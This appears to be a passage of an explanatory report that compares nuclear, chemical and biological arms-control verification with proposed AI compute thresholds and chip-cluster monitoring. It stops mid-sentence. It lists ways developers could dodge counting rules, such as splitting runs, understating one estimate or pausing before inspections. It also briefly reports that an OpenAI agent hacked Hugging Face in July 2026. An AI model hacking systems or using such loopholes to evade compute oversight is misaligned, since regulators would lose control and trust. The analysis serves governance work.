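The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) of 1991 limited each side to 6,000 long-range nuclear warheads on 1,600 missiles and bombers. Satellites can be used to count missile silos but not the warheads on each missile, so the negotiators wrote counting rules that assign an agreed number of warheads to each visible object. The U.S. Department of State's *START Treaty* gives every existing missile type a set number, regardless of how many warheads a given missile carries. A new type counts for the largest number of warheads it has released, or simulated releasing, in a flight test.

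Most new types also have a minimum warhead count, which stops a country from testing a big missile with one or two warheads and loading more later. The minimum is 40% of the weight the missile can throw, divided by the weight of the lightest warhead tested on it, rounded down. For example, if a missile can throw 3,000 kilograms and its lightest tested warhead weighs 250 kilograms, the formula gives 1,200 ÷ 250 = 4.8, so the missile counts as carrying at least four warheads even if its owner has tested it with only two.

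Other rules set when an item starts to count and resolve ambiguity against its owner. A new silo counts as holding a missile once builders have finished digging and pouring concrete, or 12 months after digging starts, whichever is earlier. An empty launcher still counts as full. A new long-range cruise missile for bombers counts as nuclear unless it is both non-nuclear and distinguishable from the nuclear kind, so its owner has a reason to make the difference visible.

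Rules like these reduce the need for inspection but make the counts less accurate. Pifer (2010) reports in *New START* that in July 2009 the rules attributed more than 5,900 warheads to the United States, which had actually deployed about 2,200. They attributed almost 3,900 to Russia, which had deployed perhaps 2,600 to 2,700. Because the rules overcounted warheads on missiles, the errors did little harm to security, but a country that removed warheads got only limited credit for it.

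The New START treaty of 2010 counted the warheads actually on each missile and allowed more on-site inspections to check them. The negotiators still counted every warhead on a long-range missile as nuclear, which spared inspectors the far more intrusive job of telling nuclear warheads from conventional ones. Each bomber counted as one warhead because neither side keeps bombers loaded from day to day, so counting actual loads would not have worked. The Federation of American Scientists (2010) objected that a bomber can carry between 6 and 20 weapons. Under this rule, 50 bombers with room for 16 weapons each would count as 50 warheads instead of 800, and their owner could use the difference to put more warheads on fast missiles.

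Politics shaped these rules as much as technology did. American negotiators had pushed for decades to discount bombers, which are slow and can be recalled. The Russians resisted sharing data from missile tests because they were developing two new missiles while the Americans were keeping their old ones. New START expired in February 2026, as Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* notes.

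### How much nuclear material is significant?

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries without nuclear weapons are not diverting material from power stations and fuel plants to build weapons. The document behind its inspections calls for "timely detection" of the diversion of "significant quantities" but does not define either phrase. Cochran (2005), in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, describes how an advisory group spent several years turning these phrases into numbers. In 1977 the group proposed values for the quantity, the time allowed for detection, and the probabilities of detection and of a false alarm, as provisional guidelines. The agency's planners have relied on these values ever since.

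The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* defines a significant quantity as the approximate amount of material from which someone might be able to make a bomb, allowing for losses in manufacture. Cochran lists the detection goals, which depend on how much work is still needed to turn the material into a bomb.

| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make weapon parts | Goal for detection |
|---|---|---|---|
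| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| The same, in pure compounds | as above | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same, in used reactor fuel | as above | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

A thief might take a kilogram at a time, so the agency also looks for "protracted diversion", in which small removals add up to a significant quantity over one accounting period.

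Cochran thinks the numbers are too lenient. An earlier NRDC report he cites estimated that the quantities were about eight times too high. The one-month goal is also longer than a prepared state would need to turn metal into weapon parts, yet too short for diplomacy to stop it. He adds that limited funding and resistance from member states keep inspections less frequent than even these goals require.

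The instruments are also not precise enough for large plants. Suppose a small plant extracts plutonium from 80 tonnes of used fuel a year. The fuel is about 1% plutonium, so the plant handles 800 kilograms of it, and its accounts are typically off by 0.5 to 1% of that, or 4 to 8 kilograms. At the upper end, measurement error could hide the loss of a significant quantity in a year. In a plant ten times the size, that could happen in little more than a month.

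Hidden plants are a separate problem. In 1993 the agency began a programme to strengthen its checks for them, which led to wider inspection powers in 1997, but they are still hard to find. Cochran quotes an estimate that a centrifuge plant able to make 25 kilograms of weapons-usable uranium a year would draw less than 100 kilowatts and cover about 500 square metres.

### Chemical and biological weapons

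The Chemical Weapons Convention bans weapons made from ingredients that industry uses every day, so it defines a chemical weapon by purpose. Any toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless its owner holds it for permitted purposes, in types and amounts that fit those purposes. Inspectors can't measure purpose, so the convention also has three lists of chemicals, called schedules, to tell them where to look. The *Annex on Chemicals*, published by the OPCW, the body that runs the convention, puts chemicals with little or no peaceful use in Schedule 1 and those that industry may make in bulk in Schedule 3. It states that the schedules "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons".

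Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, whether a site must declare a chemical or accept inspections depends on which chemical it makes and how much. Phosgene, a poison gas of the First World War that also has industrial uses, is on Schedule 3. A site that makes more than 30 tonnes of it a year must file a declaration, and one that makes more than 200 tonnes is open to inspection, according to the *Threshold List of Chemicals under Schedule-3* from India's National Authority for the convention. For some Schedule 2 chemicals, inspection starts at 10 kilograms. A company that makes 20 tonnes of phosgene a year for plastics therefore does not have to declare it, but making even one tonne for weapons breaks the treaty.

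The general ban matters because the lists change slowly. The OPCW's *Declarations Handbook* (2022) records that in 2019 the parties amended the lists for the first time since the convention took effect in 1997, adding three families of chemicals and one individual chemical to Schedule 1. Anyone who made those substances as weapons before then would already have breached the convention, but inspectors would not have been looking for them during routine inspections.

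Countries have declared 97 chemical weapons production facilities, and inspectors have confirmed the destruction of most of them, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft AI treaty that borrows from earlier arms control treaties. The Chemical Weapons Convention's strongest tool for finding undeclared activity is the "challenge inspection", which one party may demand of another, but Baker and colleagues note that no party has ever demanded one.

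The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 also bans a whole class of weapons, but it came with no verification or compliance measures (Rosenberg, *Allergic Reaction*) and has a history of notorious violations. From 1995, its members negotiated a protocol that would have added declarations and visits. In July 2001, the United States rejected the draft, and the talks collapsed.

The American negotiator, Donald Mahley, gave the reasons in a statement reproduced in International Information Programs' *U.S. Says Biological Weapons Protocol Would Not Achieve its Objectives* (2001). The chemicals used to make weapons are toxic and corrosive, and economics confines their production to a limited number of plants with recognisable equipment. If inspectors find such a plant that isn't on the list, that alone is grounds for suspicion. By contrast, almost any sizeable biological facility could do weapons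 work. Mahley estimated that the United States alone had thousands, if not tens of thousands, of relevant sites, and said they changed too often for any inventory to stay accurate.

He complained that inspectors would visit only some of the declared sites, which were themselves only some of the relevant ones. If a country had 10,000 relevant sites, declared 500 of them and received 50 visits a year, a relevant site would have, on average, a 0.5% chance of being visited each year. A government that wanted to hide something would also keep it out of the declared sites.

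Mahley's other objections were political and commercial. The United States had the largest biodefence programme of any participant and did not want to expose it. It also feared that visitors could infer trade secrets from ordinary details such as a factory's layout. Some delegations wanted the protocol to end export controls, which Washington would not accept. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Weapons Convention*, many other participants thought the draft flawed but reasonable, and the chairman stopped because he saw little sense in a deal without one of the world's largest biotechnology industries. Ward (2004) argues in *The BWC Protocol* that the talks would have reached an impasse anyway, since some states had always wanted to weaken the convention. Biology made the protocol hard to write, but its failure doesn't prove that useful verification was impossible.

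The gap between the two conventions is still wide. The chemical convention has a permanent organisation with 193 member states, which met in The Hague in November 2026 (TASS, *OPCW kicks off conference in The Hague*). Members of the biological convention were still discussing verification in a working group that August, with only five negotiating days left to finish the group's report for a 2027 conference (Nuclear Threat Initiative, *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up*, 2026).

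### Where the comparison with AI is weak

Every successful check in these treaties relied on something physical. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that AI has no equivalent. Trained experts can measure neutrons against an agreed standard, but nobody can yet examine a model's weights and convince other experts of what harm it might do. This is a serious objection to rules about how models behave, but a weaker one to rules about computing, since chips and power stations are as physical as missiles. A 2023 analysis by Mauricio Baker, summarised in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), argues that verifying AI limits could become about as manageable as nuclear arms control if governments focus on hardware and prepare early. Even so, no single reading can verify compliance at a data centre as the neutron count did for the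 SS-25, so a monitor has to combine several indirect signs.

The proxies also become outdated at different rates. The amount of plutonium in a bomb depends somewhat on the builder's skill, and the NRDC's estimates for a 20-kiloton weapon range from 6 kilograms for a beginner to 3 for an expert. But the physics doesn't change, so the agency can keep using numbers from 1977. A compute threshold becomes outdated as algorithms improve. The chemical convention's lists didn't change for 22 years. An AI agreement couldn't wait that long to update, and its institutions would also have to form quickly. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that the nuclear regime took decades to build and still has significant gaps.

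The incentives to cheat may differ too. Daley, in War on the Rocks, draws methods from arms control but doubts that its strategic logic applies to AI. Some nuclear treaties held partly because each side accepted that the other could destroy it, so a few extra warheads changed little. If a lead in AI could become permanent, a small violation might bring a much larger advantage than a few extra warheads did.

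What governments decide to count determines which treaty AI most resembles. The largest data centres are much like Mahley's chemical plants in that they are few and easy to recognise, and an undeclared one would need explaining. If the rules also cover small clusters or individual experiments, the inspectors' task is much closer to monitoring his tens of thousands of laboratories.

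## How is a training-compute threshold defined and measured?

Most laws that single out frontier AI models do so by the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train them. A compute threshold is a value of that total above which a duty or a ban applies. Existing laws impose duties such as reporting and testing above the threshold, while several treaty proposals would prohibit exceeding it. Both uses require a rule for which operations count toward the total, and the choice of rule alone can move a model across the threshold.

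### Why lawmakers chose training compute

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) points out that chips are easier to find and count than data or algorithms, and that a government can keep them from a buyer. But a chip count reveals little about any particular model, whereas training compute connects the hardware to the model trained on it.

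Developers also know the figure early, because a run that occupies thousands of chips for months has to be planned. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, estimates that a developer can be reasonably sure of crossing a threshold one to three weeks before the final pretraining run begins. Capability tests, by contrast, require a trained model. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article, points out that cutting-edge runs cost millions of dollars, so a high threshold does not affect universities and small companies.

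A compute threshold is useful only if training compute is related to what models can do. Scaling laws, which are measured relationships between training compute and a model's prediction error, provide evidence that it is. In a set of 231 language models compiled by Epoch AI, larger training runs clearly tended to produce models with lower error. Practical skills improve less smoothly with compute. Early versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero on an arithmetic test, and scores jumped only when training compute reached about 2 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP. A threshold can therefore identify runs large enough to produce unexpected skills, but it can't predict which skills will appear.

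### Two ways to count

A verifier can work out the total from the design of the model or from the machines that trained it.

The design method starts from the model's parameters (mainly its weights) and the tokens it trains on, which are words or pieces of words. Passing one token forward through the network takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working backwards to find the corrections takes about twice as many. That makes six:

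training FLOP = 6 × parameters × training tokens

A model with 4 × 10<sup>11</sup> parameters and 1.6 × 10<sup>13</sup> training tokens therefore needs 3.84 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP.

The hardware method uses the chips' peak speed and their utilisation, the share of that speed they reach in practice:

training FLOP = chips × peak FLOP per second × utilisation × seconds

For language models, utilisation is usually 20% to 60%, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data or for earlier steps to finish. If 16,000 chips with a peak of 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second run at 40% for 6 × 10<sup>6</sup> seconds (about 70 days), the total is again 3.84 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP.

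The match is exact only because these are round numbers, close to those of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. For that model, Erben and colleagues report 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> from the simple formula and 4.06 × 10<sup>25</sup> from a detailed calculation that allows for the extra work on long texts. Across 23 models whose developers had disclosed enough to use both methods, the design and hardware estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.68. That average gap is large by accounting standards but small compared with the factor of ten between the thresholds in law.

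A verifier often does not need to know the exact utilisation. If it knows only that 16,000 chips of this speed worked on a run for 70 days, the usual range of utilisation gives a total between 1.9 and 5.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. This whole estimate is above the European Union's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> and below California's of 10<sup>26</sup>. The operator would have to show the verifier its detailed logs only if the estimate spanned a threshold.

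The two methods also require the operator to disclose different things. A cloud company could supply much of the hardware data while the developer kept the model's design and the size of its dataset private. But hardware data cover everything the chips did, so they can't separate work that counts toward the threshold from other work on the same machines. The design formula can be applied to each stage of training separately, but it requires the details that developers guard most closely. Erben and colleagues prefer hardware measurement for regulation but would make developers report both figures, so that a large gap between them prompts questions.

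They would then average the two figures, but their report mistakenly gives two different methods, which a lawyer could exploit. The main text specifies the geometric mean, while the annex specifies the harmonic mean, which gives more weight to the lower figure. If the two estimates are 0.7 × 10<sup>25</sup> and 1.5 × 10<sup>25</sup>, the geometric mean is 1.02 × 10<sup>25</sup> and the harmonic mean is 0.95 × 10<sup>25</sup>, so the run would exceed the EU threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> only under the main text's method.

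Averaging also works better against honest error than against fraud. An operator can halve the geometric mean of two estimates by understating one of them fourfold. When the parties are rivals, it would probably be safer to use the higher estimate until the operator explains the gap.

### What belongs in the total

Erben and colleagues propose counting a computation toward the total if it directly changed the final model's weights or if it created training material that depended on the model's state at that moment.

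Reinforcement learning counts under this test because the model learns from its own attempts at a task. Generating the attempts can take far more compute than learning from them. AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself, used about 5.4 × 10<sup>13</sup> FLOP to generate each move and about 10<sup>11</sup> FLOP to train on it, so a rule that counted only the training step would have missed more than 99% of the compute.

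Language models can have the same problem on a smaller scale. If the 4 × 10<sup>11</sup>-parameter model generates 10<sup>13</sup> tokens of attempts and trains on a tenth of them, generation takes 8 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and training takes 2.4 × 10<sup>24</sup>. Together they add 27% to the pretraining total. Erben and colleagues estimate the post-training share at about 20% for DeepSeek's reasoning model R1, whereas one conventional stage of post-training took only about 1% for Llama 3.1.

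There is less agreement about whether to count the compute used to generate synthetic data, which is training material produced by another model. Erben and colleagues would leave this compute out if other developers could reuse the data. A company might buy the same data from a supplier, and an auditor can't easily tell whether a model wrote a given text, let alone which model produced it. But the preamble to the EU AI Act lists synthetic data generation among the activities that count, and the Commission's guidelines include it, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*.

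Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* relays a 2024 report by the research firm SemiAnalysis that Anthropic had finished training a large model, Claude 3.5 Opus, but didn't release it. Anthropic reportedly used it to generate data for the smaller Claude 3.5 Sonnet and to help score that model's answers. If so, Sonnet's training total left out much of the computing behind its abilities. Counting the data generation would capture some of that computing, but the total would still exclude Opus's training unless a rule required its inclusion.

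Distillation, in which a small "student" model learns to reproduce the outputs of a larger "teacher", widens the gap between counting rules. Erben and colleagues would count the compute used to run the teacher but not to train it. The Commission's guidelines also count the compute used to train the teacher, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). If the teacher needed 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP and the student needed 2 × 10<sup>24</sup>, the student's total is 1.02 × 10<sup>26</sup> under the guidelines but could be below 10<sup>25</sup> under Erben and colleagues' rule. Lawmakers can also mention distillation explicitly. The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 covered models distilled from a frontier model if the distillation used more than $5 million of compute.

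The total excludes failed runs and abandoned experiments because they leave nothing in the final weights. They can still use a lot of compute, so a regime that aims to slow research would have to count them some other way. The specification should also cover cases where a developer calls a run a failure and later resumes it from a saved copy. The earlier training then counts by the logic of Erben and colleagues' test, because its results survive in the weights.

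Under the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that fine-tunes or otherwise modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than one-third of the original training compute. For the 3.84 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP model, one-third is 1.28 × 10<sup>25</sup>, so a company could add 1.2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, more than the EU's threshold for the most tightly regulated models, without becoming a provider. SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, instead set a fixed threshold, treating a covered model as a new one after 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP of fine-tuning.

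The hardware estimate depends on the number format used in training, because halving the bits per number typically doubles a chip's peak speed. If a developer trained in an 8-bit format and the verifier assumed 16-bit, the estimate would be half the true total. Erben and colleagues would count every operation equally regardless of format, because models trained with the same FLOP total are nearly as good in 8-bit as in 16-bit.

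They make an exception for networks with one-bit weights, where they suggest the formula's factor of 6 might fall to about 0.16. The example run would then count as only 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. But they derive 0.16 from energy use, not from a count of operations, so a regulator shouldn't rely on it.

A cumulative total doesn't depend on where or when the training took place. If a developer stops at 0.6 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, waits a month and then does the same amount again, the model's total is 1.2 × 10<sup>26</sup>. If the training is spread over several sites, the verifier adds up the hardware records from each. Splitting a run between firms is harder to handle. One firm might train a model with 0.9 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP and sell the weights to another, which adds 0.3 × 10<sup>26</sup>. The model is then over a 10<sup>26</sup> threshold, although neither firm has used that much compute.

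Developers can also combine separately trained models. When ten models of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP each become parts of one larger model, Erben and colleagues would count only the largest, giving 10<sup>25</sup> instead of 10<sup>26</sup>. They acknowledge that a developer could hide compute this way, but had seen no sign of it. When a developer instead averages the weights of several models, they would add up the compute used to train each one. Under a treaty, counting only the largest model would encourage developers to split training runs.

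To save paperwork, they would also let developers leave out minor techniques that together make up less than 20% of the total, unless the regulator asks about them. A developer could then declare 9 × 10<sup>24</sup> when the true total was 1.1 × 10<sup>25</sup>. That may be acceptable for a reporting rule, but under a ban it could let developers exceed the limit while declaring a total below it.

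### The thresholds in law

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 set the first compute threshold to take effect. It required developers to report on models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, or 10<sup>23</sup> for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. President Trump revoked the order when he returned to office in January 2025. California's governor had already vetoed SB 1047.

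The EU AI Act uses compute to decide which general-purpose models pose "systemic risk". It presumes that a model has "high-impact capabilities" when the "cumulative amount of computation" used for its training is greater than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations. The preamble includes in this total the compute used for activities "intended to enhance the capabilities of the model prior to deployment". Providers of such models, whatever their revenue, must evaluate them, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

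The European Commission's (2025) guidelines include an annex on counting training compute. The Commission treats a model as general-purpose if its training used more than 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Providers must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the higher threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP or learning that they will, and must give their estimate and the method behind it, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*.

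The Commission gained its enforcement powers on August 2, 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The July 2026 amendments to the Act delayed other parts but left the rules for general-purpose models on schedule, according to the National Law Review.

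California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> "integer or floating-point operations". The total includes the original run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" by the developer. This wording seems to settle the case of the two firms, since the buyer's training compute is added to the seller's. Developers that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year have extra duties, including publishing a safety framework. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, largely follows California's approach.

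| Rule | Training compute | Other tests |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose model | more than 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP (Commission guidelines) | can generate language, or images or video from text |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | none, but the provider can contest the presumption |
| California SB 53 | more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations | revenue above $500 million for the fuller duties |
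| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations | revenue above $500 million |

California's threshold counts integer arithmetic, but the European text mentions only floating-point, so a developer that trained largely with integers might argue that the EU's threshold did not apply to that work.

### How closely compute tracks capability

On December 4, 2026, Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it had released that year took less than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP to train. Some of these models had advanced the frontier, and some had used far less compute. Co-founder Sam McCandlish said that outsiders generally overestimated the figures and that much recent progress had come from better algorithms, according to IT之家's Chinese news report *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, gave the same figure that day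 and added that reinforcement learning can greatly improve a model without changing its pretraining loss, IT之家 also reported.

Under California's definition, most of the year's Claude models are not frontier models, regardless of their capabilities. The law still covers Anthropic if it has trained, or begun training, at least one model above the threshold.

McCandlish said that relying only on the 10<sup>26</sup> training-compute threshold had already left an incident involving Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, outside regulation. This appears to refer to July 2026, when an OpenAI agent hacked the site. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) mentions the hack.

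The disclosure deserves some weight because AI companies normally keep such numbers secret from competitors, and McCandlish acknowledged that publishing them had a downside. But it also makes Anthropic look good, since the company believes it trains more efficiently than its peers. The figure also depends on the counting rules. If a company uses a large unreleased model to teach smaller ones, the smaller ones seem to have needed little compute when the large model's training is left out.

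One Useful Thing's *A new generation of AIs* reported in early 2025 that, according to Anthropic, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites an Epoch AI estimate that OpenAI's GPT-5, released later that year, used less pretraining compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. The article attributes this partly to a chip shortage and partly to cheaper ways of improving models. Epoch AI's researchers expected pretraining runs to grow again.

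Estimates of algorithmic efficiency measure how much less compute a developer needs to reach the same result. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* gives an older estimate that better algorithms for language models are worth a doubling of training compute every nine months. At that rate, the compute needed for a given result falls tenfold in about 30 months. The US threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP dates from October 2023, so by April 2026 a run of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP would have achieved what took 10<sup>26</sup> when the threshold was set.

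The current rate may well be faster, though nobody has a precise figure. *My picture of the present in AI*, a 2026 forum post, offers a guess that algorithms account for 60% to 80% of all AI progress, with the rest coming from more training compute and more spending on data. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi quotes a staff member of the evaluation group METR, speaking personally, who thought that compute efficiency was a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research. Erben and colleagues explain that firm numbers are scarce because measuring algorithmic gains at frontier scale means repeating enormously expensive runs. McCandlish expects progress to speed up further as AI takes over more of the research on algorithms, even if training runs stay the same size.

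Post-training also weakens the link, because a small amount of compute can produce a large gain. Erben and colleagues describe a 1.3-billion-parameter model whose score on a test of school mathematics rose from 45% to 68% after extra training that used about 2% of the original compute. They also examine a method that teaches a model to prefer better answers. Applying it to Tülu 405B took about 5 × 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP, roughly a thousandth of one percent of the 4 × 10<sup>25</sup> or so used to train the underlying model. The average score across a range of tests rose from 58.2 to 61.2, though the added compute was too small for any plausible threshold to detect.

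In 2025 they warned that compute thresholds would stop working if developers kept reusing the same base models and improved them through post-training that used little compute, but they saw no sign of this. OpenAI's figures now suggest that it partly happened. In thezvi's reading, OpenAI's pretraining barely improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and nearly all the progress came from post-training and the move to reasoning models. Pretraining has since improved again. Total training compute may also have remained a better guide than these figures suggest, because large-scale reinforcement learning uses a lot of compute and a cumulative threshold includes it.

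Inference is a bigger gap, because a training threshold doesn't capture the improvement when a model gets better results by "thinking" for longer. Sastry and colleagues also listed narrow models that have dangerous abilities but need little compute among the limits of the whole approach. The 10<sup>23</sup> threshold for biological models in Biden's order was an attempt to address that risk.

### A filter or a limit?

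*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* argues for using thresholds to select models for further scrutiny, while accepting that compute doesn't measure every risk. This is roughly how the EU's system works, since a provider can argue that its model is harmless despite exceeding 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, and the Commission can designate a model below that threshold as posing systemic risk. Mistakes in either direction can then be corrected, and at worst the developer of a harmless model has to do some paperwork.

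People who accept a compute threshold as a filter disagree about where to set it. In 2025 Erben and colleagues advised raising the EU threshold to 10<sup>26</sup> so that regulators could concentrate on the 10 to 20 most advanced models. Their forecasts of how many models would pass 10<sup>25</sup> by August 2026 or earlier ranged from 25 to about 2,000. Anthropic's policy framework, published in June 2026, recommended 10<sup>25</sup> for the United States, a tenth of the figure in California's law. The framework would also apply a financial test, so it would cover only developers whose yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose yearly AI research budget exceeds $1 billion.

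To keep the number of regulated developers or models small, Erben and colleagues raise the compute threshold, while Anthropic exempts smaller companies. Anthropic's approach has worked better so far. A threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> would have missed most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some of the kind that Erben and colleagues wanted regulators to examine. They had cautioned that their advice would probably have been different a year earlier. But Anthropic's financial test would miss a small company that trains a capable model cheaply and gives away the weights.

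The Commission has not said whether or how it will change the threshold. *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) lists a review of the threshold among those priorities. But in April, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that the Commission had not committed to an update, although experts and EU governments had urged one and tens of models were about to pass 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. Stan counted 36 staff in July in the unit that would evaluate those models.

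Whether the threshold should rise or fall over time depends on its purpose. If it is meant to pick out only the few largest runs, it has to rise as those runs grow. Erben and colleagues estimate that frontier training compute grew by a factor of four to five each year between 2018 and 2024. A threshold meant to catch every model above a fixed level of ability has to fall as algorithms improve, and as it falls it also covers more old models.

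The case for using a compute threshold as a filter is weaker when the threshold is a ceiling on what anyone may build. Regulators can still review a model that a filter missed, but a ceiling permits dangerous models below it and forbids harmless ones above it. Developers would also have a strong incentive to look for methods that need less compute. Erben and colleagues expect even reporting thresholds to encourage such research.

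A training-compute ceiling meant to hold ability constant would have to be lowered steadily, and each reduction would make verification harder because smaller clusters could reach the ceiling. At 40% utilisation, a developer needs about 40,000 chips of 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second to reach 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in 72 days, and about 4,000 to reach 10<sup>25</sup>. If the old estimate that algorithmic efficiency doubles every nine months still held, the ceiling would drop from 10<sup>26</sup> to 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP within five years, and inspectors would be looking for clusters of about 400 chips.

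## Which chips and data centres need to be watched?

An inspector looking for clusters of 400 chips must first know what counts as a chip, how one maker's chips compare with another's, and when a group of chips becomes a cluster. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty MIRI published in November 2025, gives the most complete answers so far. It aims to stop anyone from building superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than people at every intellectual task) until they can do so safely. It would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, a hundredth of California's threshold.

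### From a limit on runs to a limit on chips

The time a cluster needs to reach a training limit is the limit divided by the cluster's useful speed. Nvidia's H100, the AI chip that researchers use as a yardstick, has a peak speed of about 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic. At 40% utilisation, it does about 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful FLOP per second. Sixteen H100s do 6.4 × 10<sup>15</sup>, so they need about five years to reach 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, while a thousand need about 29 days.

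| H100s in the cluster | Time to 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Time to 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | Time to 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5 years | 50 years | 500 years |
| 100 | 289 days | 8 years | 79 years |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 289 days | 8 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 289 days |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days |

A lone 1,000-chip cluster would take eight years of training to exceed a limit of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, so it is hardly worth watching under that limit. It could exceed a limit of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP within a month.

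MIRI's times are shorter because it assumes 50% utilisation and 8-bit arithmetic, which doubles the H100's speed. On those assumptions, 16 chips would take two years and 1,000 chips would take 11.7 days. A drafter should probably use the shorter times, since a cheat would choose the fastest method.

The same arithmetic shows how often inspectors must visit. With visits every 90 days, a 1,000-chip site could complete three runs of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP between inspections. A 100-chip site would need only two visits a year for at least one to fall during any such run. A 10,000-chip site would need a visit every other day, which in practice means resident inspectors or permanent instruments. The IAEA's detection goals for nuclear material follow similar reasoning.

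But a visit is useful only if inspectors can learn what the chips have done since the last one. Training limits are cumulative, so an operator could stop a run before the inspectors arrived and resume it after they left. More frequent visits would not solve this unless the site keeps trustworthy records of use.

### What counts as an AI chip

Scher and Thiergart take their definition from US export controls, which identify chips by total performance, performance for their size, or whether the maker markets them for data centres. The US government had already revised those criteria once because the first version did not keep up with new chips. MIRI's draft covers chips "designed primarily for AI computations" and other hardware that people could repurpose, and leaves the exact wording to an annex. According to the draft, no clear line separates AI chips from the rest, so doubtful cases are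 decided by computing power. A large enough group of chips needs monitoring if its owner could set them up to train or run AI.

Today's AI chips are easy to recognise because they have a lot of fast memory and special circuits for multiplying matrices. MIRI thinks most ordinary processors, and most graphics chips made for uses outside data centres, are too weak to need monitoring for now, though states will have to revisit this as algorithms improve. Scher and Thiergart worry about people pooling gaming hardware, as cryptocurrency miners have done, and monitoring that hardware would intrude on private life. But they expect whistleblowers or intelligence services would notice anyone collecting enough of it.

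To compare different chips, the draft multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in the numbers it works with. An H100 does 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its score is 989 × 16 = 15,824. It is about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, so its score there is almost the same. Dividing another chip's score by 15,824 gives its size in H100-equivalents. For Epoch AI's public estimates, its *AI Chip Users Documentation* instead compares chips only by their 8-bit speed, which is 1,979 trillion operations per second for an H100.

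The choice of number format matters for chips that favour one format. A chip that does 500 trillion operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic and 2,000 trillion in 8-bit counts as half an H100 by its 16-bit score and a whole one by its 8-bit score. Twenty-four such chips would therefore count as 12 H100s or 24, which puts them either below or above the draft's registration threshold of 16. The draft's formula does not specify which format to use. Using the highest score would be safer.

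### When chips become a cluster

The draft requires monitoring for any "covered chip cluster", a group of chips with more computing power or more memory than 16 H100s. Chips belong to the same group if they are in the same place, if the connections between their machines carry more than 25 gigabits per second in total, or if they work together on a job. Two eight-chip H100 servers in one building are exempt because they only reach the limit, but adding a third brings all 24 chips under the rules. Internet connections outside data centres are normally slower than the bandwidth threshold, so home computers don't become a cluster merely by being online.

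MIRI set the threshold at 16 partly because few individuals own that many chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. A higher threshold would let unmonitored clusters reach the banned level too quickly. MIRI expects a threshold of 16 to be difficult to enforce and a lower one to be even harder, but it suggests that the threshold might later have to drop to 8.

The draft sets different rules for different amounts of training:

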